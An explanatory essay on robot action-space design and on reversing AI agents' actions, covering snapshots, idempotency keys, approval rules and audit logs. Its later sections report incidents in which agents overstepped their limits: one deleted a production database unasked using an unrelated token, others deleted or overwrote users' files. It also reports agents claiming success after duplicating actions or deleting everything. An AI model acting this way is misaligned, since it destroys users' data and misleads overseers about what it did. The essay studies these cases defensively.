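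Most current policies also predict a chunk of actions at once, perhaps a second or two of movement, and process a new camera image only after the robot has carried out some or all of that chunk. Finally, the controller can hold the arm rigidly to its target or let it give way when something pushes against it.

### Increments against absolute targets

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, trained more than 500 policies on human demonstrations and ran over 13,000 attempts on real robots. In the single-arm tasks, the robot touched a cube, picked up a cup, or put a cup on a plate. The average scores out of 100 were:

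| Policy and command | Absolute targets | Increments |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, hand pose | 69.0 | 89.6 |
| Regression, joint angles | 77.3 | 88.0 |
| Flow matching, hand pose | 74.0 | 91.4 |
| Flow matching, joint angles | 85.0 | 95.9 |

A regression policy predicts a single movement, which can be a useless average if there are several good ways to move. A flow-matching policy starts from random noise and gradually turns it into one of the possible movements. Increments helped both kinds of policy, and Feng and colleagues think this is because a short displacement is easier to infer from an image than a position in room-wide coordinates.

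The scores give partial credit, for example half marks for touching the cup without lifting it, so a 20-point gain doesn't mean that 20% more attempts succeeded. The advantage also isn't quite as consistent as the paper describes. In a task where one arm put a cube into a bowl held by the other, with 500 demonstrations and hand-pose commands, absolute targets outscored increments by 78.3 to 71.7 with flow matching and by 68.5 to 65.2 with regression.

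Whether joint angles or hand poses worked better depended on the type of policy and the number of demonstrations. With increments and 100 demonstrations, the regression policy scored 75.6 with hand poses and 69.7 with joint angles. With 500 demonstrations, joint angles were slightly ahead, at 91.3 against 90.0. The flow-matching policy did better with joint angles at both numbers of demonstrations.

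Hand poses worked better when the researchers adapted a general-purpose robot model, π0, or trained one policy for two differently built arms. That makes sense, because a command such as "elbow to 90°" puts the hand in different places on different arms. In earlier simulations by Martín-Martín and colleagues, policies that controlled joints failed when moved to another make of arm, while those that controlled the hand often still worked.

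### How errors grow within a chunk

Suppose a policy predicts 16 forward movements of 1 cm each, and each prediction is 1 mm too long. If each movement is measured from the previous target, the errors add up and the last target is 16 mm off. The policy could instead predict positions of 1 cm, 2 cm, 3 cm and so on, all measured from where the hand was at the start of the chunk. With the same 1 mm error in each number, the last target is 1 mm off. A gripper with 1 cm to spare around a cup would miss it using increments but grasp it using positions measured from the start.

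Feng and colleagues derive a general limit. Write ε₁, ε₂, … for the errors in the predicted numbers. The error in the target at step j is:

measured from the previous target: eⱼ = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εⱼ

measured from the chunk's start: eⱼ = εⱼ

Whole chunks are compared by the square root of the sum of their squared errors. Measuring each step from the start of the chunk multiplies this total by 1, as absolute targets do, so it doesn't grow. Measuring each step from the previous one multiplies the list of errors by a matrix L, which has ones on and below its diagonal and zeros above.

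The most that L can enlarge any list is its largest singular value. That is easiest to find from the inverse of L, which subtracts from each entry the one before it. The smallest singular value of the inverse is 2 sin(π/(4k+2)) for a chunk of k steps, and L's largest is one divided by that:

largest growth = 1 / (2 sin(π/(4k+2))) ≈ (2k+1)/π

The limit is about 10.5 for 16 steps and about 38.5 for 60 steps. In the example, the total grows from 4 mm to 38.7 mm, a factor of 9.7, so a steady bias comes close to the worst case. Random errors partly cancel, so if the 16 errors were independent and typically 1 mm in size, the last target would typically be 4 mm off.

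The comparison assumes that a policy predicts both kinds of number equally well. This slightly favors measuring from the start, because the hand's displacement after 16 steps is larger than a single step and harder to predict. On the real robot, measuring from the start still did better on all three single-arm tasks, by more than 10 points on average.

The formula covers errors in the predictions, but the arm can also fall short of a correct command. Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning*, distinguish increments added to the arm's measured position from increments added to its last target. If the arm covers only 8 mm of every 10 mm step, increments added to the measured position move it 12.8 cm in 16 steps instead of 16 cm. If the controller adds them to the last target instead, the final target is 16 cm from the start,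 and the arm can catch up.

Increments also go wrong if the policy and the harness use different starting points. *VLA Foundry* (2026) measures from the robot's actual pose at the moment of prediction, and *AIRoA-0* (2026) from its pose when the observation is taken. The policy in *Diffusion Policy* (2023) needed 0.1 seconds to compute its actions. If an arm moves at 0.1 m/s during that time and the harness adds the increments to the arm's new position instead of the observed one, every target in the chunk is 1 cm too far along. A coding agent makes the same kind of mistake when it changes folders and then uses a path relative to the old one.

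When a chunk is longer, its later movements rely on an older image. Feng and colleagues trained their policies to predict 60 steps, or two seconds of movement, and varied how many steps the robot carried out before looking again. Absolute targets worked best with more steps and increments with fewer, so in the main experiments they used 60 steps for absolute targets and 30 for increments.

### Why earlier studies favoured absolute positions

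*Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024) still summarised the experimental evidence as favouring absolute positions over increments. Part of that evidence came from *Diffusion Policy*, whose method did consistently better with position commands than with velocity commands. A velocity command is much like an increment that builds on the last one, because the arm's position is the sum of all its movements so far. *Diffusion Policy* gives the build-up of errors as one likely reason for the difference.

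The other reason it suggests is that diffusion policies are good at handling choices between distinct routes, which differ more in position than in velocity, as when an arm can go round an object on either side. Two older methods in the same comparison did worse with position commands than with velocity commands, so even in 2023 the best action space depended on the policy.

Since then, many researchers have switched to increments measured from the chunk's start. *Universal Manipulation Interface* used them to learn from people carrying handheld grippers. Absolute targets need one coordinate system for all the recordings, which is hard to define when people record in many places. *AIRoA-0* also measures its targets from the chunk's start, so the same numbers describe a motion whether a person or a robot is holding the grippers.

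This change doesn't fully explain the reversal. Even if step-by-step increments lowered the score of Feng and colleagues' regression policy by about 10 points in hand-pose control, the policy would still have scored nearly 80, well above the 69.0 for absolute targets. Differences in tasks, robots and training methods presumably account for the rest.

More recent evidence mostly favours increments. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (Zuo, An and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in simulation. On the standard tasks, policies using increments succeeded 98.4% of the time and those using absolute targets 94.4%. On versions with changes such as altered cameras, lighting and layouts, the figures were 85.8% and 61.1%. Writing the hand's rotation in a different mathematical form raised the second figure to 71.7%, so that choice accounted for over a third of the gap. Absolute targets did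 better when the robot started from an unfamiliar posture, perhaps because they pull the arm back to positions covered in training.

The evidence is less clear for robots with more joints. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) trained robot hands with increments added to the previous target, which did about as well as absolute targets in one setting and much worse in another. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) compared three representations for a robot that moves its whole body and chose absolute joint targets. For one or two arms working at a table, increments measured from the start of the chunk look like the better default.

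### Speed caps and repeated commands

If an interface accepts increments of at most 1 cm and runs at 20 steps a second, the commanded speed of the hand can't exceed 0.2 m/s, however bad the policy's output is. Absolute targets have no built-in speed limit. If the hand is at 10 cm and the policy wrongly sends 60 cm, reaching that target in one step would require a speed of 10 m/s. A real arm can't move that fast, but its controller may accelerate it as hard as the motors allow.

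A controller can apply the same cap to absolute targets by moving the hand at most 1 cm towards the target in each step. Limiting the range of absolute targets keeps the hand inside a safe region, while limiting the range of increments keeps it slow. A long series of small increments can still take the hand off the edge of the table, so a robot needs both checks. In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026) ended a trial whenever the hand left a permitted region.

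Aljalbout and colleagues measured how often policies break an arm's motion limits. They trained more than 250 policies by trial and error in simulation, with 13 action spaces, and counted the steps on which a policy violated at least one limit, such as those on acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). The tasks were to reach a point and to push a box. Seven of the action spaces show the pattern:

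| Command | Steps over a limit, reaching | Steps over a limit, pushing | Real-robot success, reaching | Real-robot success, pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute joint angles | 100% | 100% | 6% | 4% |
| Joint increments from measured position | 14% | 98% | 86% | 48% |
| Joint increments from last target | 0% | 3% | 69% | 36% |
| Joint velocities | 0% | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Absolute hand poses | 26% | 92% | 25% | 57% |
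| Hand increments from measured pose | 21% | 35% | 44% | 55% |
| Hand increments from last target | 13% | 99% | 68% | 73% |

Policies with absolute joint targets broke a limit on every step. Policies with two kinds of increment also broke a limit on nearly every step of the pushing task, because a cap on step size limits speed but not acceleration. A hand that moves 1 cm forward in one step and 1 cm back in the next stays within the cap, but at 20 steps a second its velocity has to change by 0.4 m/s within one step.

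On the real arm, a filter and a rate limiter protected the motors by smoothing the commands before they arrived. As a result, the arm no longer responded to commands as the simulated arm had in training, which helps explain why absolute joint targets almost never succeeded. Adding the limiter to the simulation made learning much worse. The 100% figure probably doesn't carry over to policies like those of Feng and colleagues, which copy human demonstrations and whose training doesn't encourage such violent movements.

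Absolute commands are safer to repeat than incremental ones. If a network fault delivers "move the hand to 40 cm" twice, the second copy does nothing, but a second copy of "move forward 1 cm" moves the hand another centimetre. Losing an increment leaves the hand 1 cm short until the policy corrects it, while a lost absolute command is made up for by the next target. Retries cause the same problem in software. For example, an agent that reruns a program that issues refunds may issue them twice.

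Repeating an absolute command is harmless only if the repeat arrives promptly. If the hand has moved on to 55 cm, a delayed copy of "move to 40 cm" moves it back, possibly while it is holding a full cup. Numbering the commands lets the controller discard old ones. Increments measured from the chunk's start can be as safe to repeat as absolute targets if the harness converts them into positions once and resends those positions.

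### Pressing on a table

A compliant controller makes the arm behave as if a spring connected it to its target. When the arm is at rest, the force is:

force = stiffness × distance between the target and the arm

Suppose the policy misjudges the height of a table and sends a target 2 cm below its surface. The hand stops at the surface, and the spring pushes it down. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre (N/m), the hand presses with 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-kilogram bag. At 5,000 N/m, it presses with 100 newtons, so the same position error may do much more harm.

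Low stiffness makes an arm gentler but can leave it too weak for its task. In simulations by Martín-Martín and colleagues, a soft arm couldn't overcome the friction of a door, while a stiff one opened it but used more force than necessary. The researchers therefore let the policy choose the stiffness along with each movement. When wiping a table, these policies pressed with 28 newtons on average, below the arm's payload limit of 40 newtons. Policies with other action spaces either pressed harder or pressed too lightly to wipe the table, although training penalised excessive force for all of them. On a real arm with no force sensing, the best policy wiped a whiteboard in eight of ten trials. In one of the two failures, the arm moved abruptly and triggered a safety stop.

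The contact force also depends on whether the controller adds each increment to the hand's measured position or to the last target. Suppose the hand is already touching a table, and the policy sends sixteen 1 cm increments towards it at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m. If the controller adds each increment to the measured position, the target never gets more than 1 cm below the surface, and the force stays at about 10 newtons. If it adds them to the last target, the target ends up 16 cm below the surface and the force reaches 160 newtons. Adding to the last target lets a lagging arm catch up in free space, but it is more dangerous when something blocks the arm, unless the controller also limits how far the target can get ahead of the hand.

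Azimi and colleagues counted collisions on a real arm. Their policies learned in simulation and then had to pick up a block in 12 trials and push it around in ten:

| Command | Blocks picked up | Median distance pushed | Median collisions while pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand increments | 42% | 5 cm | 0 |
| Hand velocities | 0% | 0 cm | 2.5 |
| Joint increments | 100% | 10 cm | 0 |
| Joint velocities | 100% | 41 cm | 8 |

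Joint velocities worked best and gave the smoothest movement, but they caused the most collisions, mostly by hitting the block's edges hard. Pushing the block four times as far gives more chances to hit it, but not enough to explain a rise from zero to eight. The researchers attribute the gentler contact with increments to the controller that carried them out, which they had tuned to be soft. Velocity commands went through a different controller, so the result is better evidence about stiffness than about increments.

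A policy can also receive force readings and still press too hard. *Compliance for Free* (2026) compared policies that wiped ink off a board. One received the contact force at every step but could only output rigid position targets, and it pressed hardest without removing more ink. A policy with fixed stiffness and no force readings triggered six protective stops (automatic shutdowns of the robot) in 24 attempts. The paper's own policy, which varies its stiffness, triggered one. With so few attempts, some of that difference could be luck, but the policies differed more clearly in protective stops than in task success. The varying-stiffness policy completed half of its attempts, and a policy like the one with force readings but rigid targets could score close to that while pressing much harder.

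The fixed-stiffness policy still completed a third of its attempts, so comparing success rates alone would have hidden most of the difference in safety.

Training can also reduce contact forces without changing the action space. *PAC-ACT* (2026) penalised excessive force while training an existing policy further, and the highest force in any attempt fell from 8,452 to 121 newtons. The paper's other figures are harder to use, because it gives the original policy a median peak force of 105 newtons but reports that only 20% of that policy's attempts exceeded 60 newtons. These figures can't both describe the same attempts, since a median of 105 means that at least half exceeded 60.

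### Guards that limit force

*CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026) ends a trial if the contact force exceeds 30 newtons for three readings in a row, so that one noisy reading doesn't stop the robot. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, sets a new stiffness about every half-second. A hand moving at 0.2 m/s travels 10 cm in that time. The model is far too slow to react to an unexpected collision, so the fast controller has to limit the force until the next update.

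*OmniVIC* (2025) limits the stiffness its model can choose to 300–1,000, presumably in N/m. A target 2 cm inside a table then produces a force of 6 to 20 newtons once the robot is at rest. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, describes other action spaces designed to make such limits easier to impose. These limits resemble the minimum and maximum in a tool's schema, except that they limit the harm even when the target is wrong.

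Another option is to command the force itself. In *Force2Act* (2026), the controller regulates force in the direction that presses on a surface and follows position commands in the other directions. If the policy misjudges the table's height by 2 cm, the hand still presses with roughly the requested force. But force commands in general assume contact. Without a table, a hand commanded to press down would keep moving until it met something.

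*Contact Harness* (2026) is designed for agents in which a vision-language model chooses each movement. If the model commands the hand to move 5 cm along a table and 1 cm into it, and the force passes a soft limit, the harness drops the downward part of the command and keeps the sideways part, which is still useful. A resolver for code edits can't safely do the same, because applying half an edit usually leaves a broken program.

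### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A robot working through a chunk of actions relies on an outdated observation, as an agent does when it clicks on an old screenshot. At 0.2 m/s, a hand moves 20 cm during a one-second chunk, and if somebody moves the cup in that time, the gripper misses it. Looking more often helps in both cases.

Small errors have very different effects in code editing and robot control, though. A line number that is off by one overwrites the wrong code. A hand that is 1 mm off usually still grasps the cup, and the policy can try to correct the remaining error using the next image. We therefore can't infer much about robots from error rates for line numbers. Robots can tolerate approximate targets that would be too risky in a code editor, as long as the errors don't build up.

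Refusing a command is also less safe for a robot. A resolver that rejects an edit leaves the file unchanged, but an arm is still moving when its controller rejects a command in mid-motion. Braking at 2 m/s², the arm travels another centimetre from a speed of 0.2 m/s and another 25 cm from 1 m/s. Even a stopped arm can do harm, because one that holds a target 2 cm inside a table keeps pressing with 20 newtons. Backing away may be better, but not if the arm is supporting something heavy. A robot therefore needs a planned response to a refused command, although no response can undo effects such as a spilled drink.

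Limits on speed and force reduce the damage from almost any error, including unforeseen ones, but they don't help the robot choose the right object. If two identical cups stand on a table and one contains somebody's medicine, an arm can pick up the wrong one even while moving slowly, gently and accurately. The command contains only a cup's position, so the controller can't check whether it is the intended cup.

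## Undoing an action

Some wrong actions get past every check, and the damage then depends on whether anyone can reverse them. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. There must be a full record of that state, whoever restores it must already have permission to write it back, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the changed state. A log of old values meets the first condition but not necessarily the other two.

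A draft set of labels covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. Of the 203 tools that change something, it classes 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable at a known cost, 39 as hard to recover from and 115 as irreversible. These labels are rough. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools again, mostly by approving an AI's proposals, only 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more pessimistic.

One label per tool is also too coarse, because the same command can be recoverable in one program but not in another. In their tests, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three brought back unsaved text from a rich-text editor.

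### Five means of recovery

| Means | How it works | What the interface must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse operation | A second command puts the old value back | The exact target and the old value |
| Snapshot | The harness copies the state before the action and can restore the copy | Access to everything the action may change, and storage the agent can't reach |
| Staged change | The change waits as a draft until a separate command commits it | A commit command and a view of the draft |
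| Compensating action | A new action offsets the first, as a refund offsets a charge | A paired action and the identifier of whatever the first action created |
| Idempotency key | The service recognises a repeated request and doesn't carry it out again | A key in the command and a service that stores keys |

The form of a command determines whether its log entry is enough to build the inverse. In the settings file, the command "set `keep_days` in `production` to 90" doesn't contain the old value, 30, so the harness has to read and save that value before running the command. A quoted edit contains both the old and the new text, and swapping them gives the inverse. This doesn't work for a plain deletion, because the new text is empty and the inverse has nothing to search for. If the quotation includes a neighbouring line that stays in the file, the inverse can search for that line and restore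 the deleted text next to it.

An inverse action has its own target reference, which can go out of date. A common way to undo a commit, Git's unit of saved changes, is to reset the branch to `HEAD~1`, the commit before the latest one. Waghmare and Sufi tried this after a colleague had added a commit on top of the agent's. The reset removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. `HEAD~1` is a positional reference that depends on which commit is latest, so the harness should check that the latest commit is still the agent's before resetting.

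For a database, the undo method was to save the old value and send a conditional inverse, such as "set this back to 30 if it is still 90". This restored the row the agent had changed and kept later edits to other rows. If someone had since changed the same row, the inverse matched nothing, so the newer value remained.

A snapshot doesn't require anyone to work out an inverse, which suits shell commands and programs with many effects. Snapshots can also add little delay. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that takes a snapshot of the agent's sandbox after every tool call. On nine system-administration tasks, this added 1% to the running time, compared with 20% for full copies. But the copy must be stored where the agent can't delete it. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that the law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber pages and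 lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them from Dropbox's version history, which was outside the agent's reach.

Staging an action delays its effects, which avoids the need to reverse them. *Cordon* (2026) treats a whole task as one transaction and holds external effects back until the task commits. In 15 scripted runs of failed agents, rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds. However, a staged action has no real result yet. If an agent stages an order, any later step that needs the order number has to wait.

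Compensation comes from database research. *POLAR* (2026) traces it to the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. A saga splits a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating step that undoes it. If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then can't get a car, the harness cancels the hotel and then the flight. Cancelling the hotel requires the booking number, which appears only in the hotel's reply, so the system in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs the outputs of each call as well as its inputs.

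If that system finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This seems a bad default, since sending an email has a side effect but no compensating action. Waghmare and Sufi treat an unknown tool as irreversible, which is safer.

The agent may also lack permission to compensate, for example if it can create charges but not refund them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a rule permitting an action should also permit its compensation. That helps only if the compensation is safe. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table and somebody else added a row. Dropping the table returned the database to its original state but also deleted the other person's row.

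### Sending the same command twice

Agents and harnesses often repeat a command because the first reply got lost. Whether the repeat does harm depends partly on how the command names its target. In the settings file, line 3 is the staging copy of `keep_days = 30` and line 4 is the heading `[production]`. Suppose each of these commands arrives twice:

| Command | What the second copy does |
|---|---|
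| Delete line 3 | Deletes the `[production]` heading, which has moved up to line 3 |
| Delete line 3 if its tag still matches | Refused, barring a chance match |
| Replace the quoted lines `host = db-a` and `keep_days = 30` with `host = db-a` | Refused, because the two lines no longer occur together |
| Replace the quoted line `host = db-b` with itself and a new port line | Adds a second port line |
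| Set `keep_days` in `production` to 90 | Nothing, unless someone has changed the value in between |

After the two deletions by line number, the production host is in the staging section, and the agent has received a success message both times. The quoted deletion fails the second time without changing the file, but the agent then has to realise that "not found" may mean the first attempt worked.

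The fourth row is an exception, because quoting the old text does not protect against a repeated edit. The old text is still in the file after the first edit, and still unique, so even a strict resolver accepts the edit again. Many insertions by string replacement have this form. Also quoting the line after the insertion point would make the repeat fail, because the inserted line would separate the two quoted lines and the quotation would no longer match.

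### When the reply gets lost

Repeating a text edit can fail safely because the old text is no longer there to match, but a tool call that charges a card has no such check. If the call times out, the charge may or may not have gone through. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran two small Llama models on 12 workflows, once normally and once with a write whose acknowledgement never arrived. The agents succeeded in 83.54% of the normal runs. Of those successes, only 46.72% were repeated when the acknowledgement was lost.

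When the harness simply retried after an error, 53.33% of the trials produced a duplicate effect. Attaching an idempotency key to every write eliminated duplicates on the three services that supported the keys, but lowered the overall rate only to 45.42% because the other nine services did not support them.

Stronger models can often check for themselves whether a write succeeded. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models in 25,930 episodes with six simulated services. When a write had succeeded and only its acknowledgement was missing, the frontier models duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before retrying. These models had instructions to do everything exactly once.

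Looking didn't help when the original request was still on its way. The same models then duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. Li proves that no amount of checking can fix this without a known limit on how long a request may take. The argument runs as follows:

1. The agent's request times out, and the service's records show no charge.
2. Either the request is lost, or it is still on its way. Until it arrives, both cases look the same to the agent.
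3. If the request is lost, the agent can finish the task only by sending it again.
4. A policy that does so will also send it again in the other case, and the original then arrives as well.

When the network itself delivered a request twice, the rate was 74%, and no later decision by the agent could have prevented the duplicate.

An idempotency key solves both problems. The agent attaches a key to the first attempt and reuses it for every retry. The service stores the key with the result, and if it receives the same key again, it returns the stored result without acting. When Li changed the services so that every write accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of episodes, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. All the remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it when they retried. When a guard attached the keys automatically, every required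 effect happened exactly once in 99% of episodes.

The way the key is chosen can also cause errors. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the current block of time. A retry just after one block ends gets a new key and can duplicate the action. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key from selected inputs and by default returns the first result for any repeat within 24 hours. If a customer wants two identical gift cards on one day, the second order never happens, but the agent gets a success message. The harness can avoid both errors by creating a random key for each intended action and reusing it for retries.

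### Undo needs a trigger

In 90% of the episodes in which Li's agents duplicated an effect, they reported the task as completed. Even if the services had offered full refunds, nobody would have asked for one. Althoubi makes the same objection to relying on rollback, which starts only when someone observes an error.

Rollback can also discard more work when an error is discovered late. Suppose an agent edits the wrong function at step 12 and a test fails at step 20. The harness needs a snapshot from before step 12, and restoring it discards the eight steps that followed. In general, undoing an error noticed after d steps requires snapshots that go back d steps and can discard d steps of later work.

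Suppose each later step has a chance p of revealing the error, independently of the others, and the harness can reach back at most k steps. Then:

P(error found too late) = (1 − p)^k

If each step has a 10% chance of revealing the error (p = 10%) and the harness keeps the last 20 snapshots (k = 20), then in about 12% of cases the harness no longer has the right snapshot when the error is revealed. If no step can reveal the error, p is zero and no number of snapshots is enough.

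The later work need not all be lost. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of reversing an agent's edit after somebody else had changed the same file:

| Method | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole file | Erases the later edit | Erases the later edit |
| Restore only if the file hasn't changed since | Refuses | Refuses |
| Three-way merge | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one | Refuses |

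The table is based on small artificial files, so it shows what each method does, not how often merges succeed in practice. A merge also compares only text, so if the agent wrote code at step 15 that depends on its mistake at step 12, the merge can remove the mistake and leave code that no longer works.

Rolling back an agent's context can cause it to repeat actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the context, which the harness can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which it can restore only in part. If the harness cuts the context back to a point before the agent sent an email, the agent may send it again. The harness therefore needs a record of external effects that survives the rollback.

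An available undo can also make agents less careful. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say (2026)* tested 13 agents with commands whose target was ambiguous because the agent saw only part of a list. In one version, four agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. Acting would be reasonable if they told the user, who could then reverse a wrong choice. In another version, 12 agents acted, and 11 of them told the user in at most half of the runs where they did.

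### Overwritten and deleted files

In the Gemini CLI case from July 2025, the agent moved files one by one into a folder that didn't exist, and each overwrote the one before. According to the AI Incident Database, attempts to revert the moves reportedly failed. This is to be expected, because reversing the moves can recover only the last file moved. A list of moves contains the files' old and new names but not the contents of the overwritten files.

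A move command that accepts only an existing folder as its destination would have rejected every move. One that cannot overwrite files would have renamed the first file and left the others in place. A snapshot of the folder would have made the loss easy to repair. None of these would have corrected the agent's belief that the folder existed, and the agent had already missed one error message.

*Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a similar loss. An agent wrote a renaming script for one shell and ran it in another, overwriting 883 files, presumably because many of them received the same new name. If so, a command that refuses to overwrite would have prevented this loss too. The user looked for local snapshots but found none.

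OpenAI's coding agent Codex deleted some users' files for a different reason. `$HOME` is a variable that holds the path of the user's home folder. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted by Simon Willison (2026), explains that the model tried to point this variable at a temporary folder and then deleted the home folder by mistake. A command to delete `$HOME` looks the same whichever folder the variable holds, and writing out the temporary folder's full path would remove that ambiguity. If a harness starts a new shell for each command, a value set in one command is gone by the next, though Sottiaux doesn't say whether this was the cause. He adds that the deletions were most common when users ran Codex with full access and no sandbox.

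### A production database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies. The founder, Jer Crane, gives this account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on the staging system when it hit a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a `volumeDelete` call whose only argument was the volume's identifier. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

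More than 30 hours later, Crane was working from a three-month-old backup and rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. Railway has since recovered all the data, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps off-site backups for disasters, and Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had only made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable.

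The identifier was exact, and the service deleted the volume it referred to. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An explanation written afterwards is weak evidence of what led a model to act, but if this one is accurate, a required `environment` argument would have stopped the call, because the service could have compared "staging" with the volume's real use and refused.

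A narrower token might have stopped it too. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could delete volumes. Abdelwahab responds that Railway offers tokens limited to one project and environment, but admits that its pages didn't make clear which kind to choose.

Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. His suggestions include typing the volume's name and approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name would probably protect less, since an agent can type a name as easily as an identifier, while a text message to the owner's phone would involve a person.

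Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could cancel them, but the programming interface the agent used deleted volumes at once. Railway has since given both the same delay. If the delay had been in place, customers would still have had an outage, but Crane noticed the deletion quickly and could have ended the outage by cancelling it. The delay and the other measures would have limited the harm from the agent's bad decision to delete a volume, but they wouldn't have changed that decision.

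### Effects that no interface reverses

Deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. If an agent publishes a password, the password's owner can change it but can't tell whether somebody copied the data it protected. A refund returns a mistaken payment, but the customer may have missed another bill in the meantime. For this reason, Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

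*GoEX* (2024) proposed letting agents act first and having people check the results. People could undo wrong actions, and "damage confinement" would limit the harm from those that couldn't be undone. The paper noted that undo is feasible in files and databases where the system has full access, but may not be in an email service such as Gmail. *NaSh* (2025) suggested that every call to a service return the conditions for undoing it, including any deadline. If one service calls several others, the earliest deadline applies to the whole action. An agent or harness could then see how long it has to find and undo a mistake.

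The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer included a way to reverse external effects.

Delaying an irreversible action leaves time to cancel it. Email programs with an "undo send" button do this by holding the message for a few seconds. This helps a person who spots a wrong address right after clicking, but does little when nobody is watching the agent. A long delay doesn't work for urgent messages. Delay therefore suits deletions best, since people rarely need data to disappear at once.

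Where waiting isn't practical, the harness can ask the user for confirmation before acting. It shouldn't rely on the model to ask. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), an instruction changed from archiving one file to permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted everything without asking whether the user meant it, and reported success.

The difficulty is deciding when an agent should ask for approval. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs and counted how often different rules would have required it. Their data included 1,209 ordinary runs and 29 attacks in which they could identify the harmful action.

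| Ask before | Requests in ordinary runs | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Severe actions only | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Every write | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Irreversible and hard-to-reverse actions, including possible leaks | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

The last rule caught 11 more harmful actions than asking before every write, with only nine more requests. All 11 involved fetching web pages, which looks like reading but can send private data to an outsider in the page's address. The gain depends on how the researchers chose to classify web access. When they treated it as ordinary reading, the rule caught 18 harmful actions.

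Asking before every write and the leak-aware rule both average about 1.6 approval requests per ordinary run. People who have to approve something in nearly every task may stop reading what they approve, so a harness should ask only about actions it can't snapshot, stage or delay. The request should also identify the real target. A person asked to approve deleting volume `3d2c42fb` has no reason to object, but might well do so if told that it contains the production bookings.

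## What the record of an action tells a reviewer

If a log identifies a deleted volume only as `3d2c42fb`, a reviewer can't tell what the agent deleted. To judge an action, a reviewer needs to know which object the agent acted on, the object's state before and after, and who authorised the action. Few commands contain all of this, so the harness has to store other records with them, and which records it needs depends on the form of the command.

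### One deletion recorded four ways

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove a former customer, Acme Ltd, from a company's database. Depending on the action interface, the log might contain `click(412, 318)`, or a click on "Delete" in the row "Acme Ltd", or `delete_customer(id=1043, expected_name="Acme Ltd")`. The agent might also have written a script:

```python
for c in inactive_customers(since="2025-01-01"):
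    delete_customer(c.id)
```

| Log entry | Shows which customer? | Shows the earlier state? | What to store beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click at coordinates | No | No | Screenshots from when the agent looked, from just before the click and from after it |
| Click on a named button | By name, if the name is unique | No | The element tree before and after, with the chosen button marked |
| Typed call | Yes | Only the name | A diff, which here means the full record before the deletion and a check that it has gone |
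| Script | No | No | The code, and an execution trace with the real arguments and result of every call |

To check a click, a reviewer needs two screenshots taken before it, the first to show what the agent meant to click and the second to show what it hit. The log should also give the coordinates that the harness sent to the screen, since the model may have used a different scale. Even then, a screenshot shows the text in a row but usually not the record's number, so the reviewer can't tell from it which of two customers called Acme Ltd the agent deleted.

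The record of a click on a named button has a similar weakness. If two rows match and the resolver takes the first, the log entry is the same whichever row the user meant. The log therefore has to include both the agent's reference and the row the resolver chose. Rerunning the script's query won't show which customers were deleted, because they no longer appear in the results.

Kim and colleagues write that the commands in their code structure editor, CODESTRUCT, yield "explicit and analyzable action traces". An entry that names a function is surely easier to read than one with two line numbers, but they measured solved tasks, errors and cost, not how well reviewers understood the traces. If a file has two functions called `backup_dir`, the name alone doesn't show which one changed.

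None of the four entries shows who authorised the deletion. If the agent works in the user's browser session, the database's own log will list the deletion as the user's. The harness has to record the user's request, the account or token the agent used, and any approval. The token alone can be misleading evidence of authorisation, because it may permit more than its owner intended, as in the PocketOS case.

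### Sent, delivered and effective

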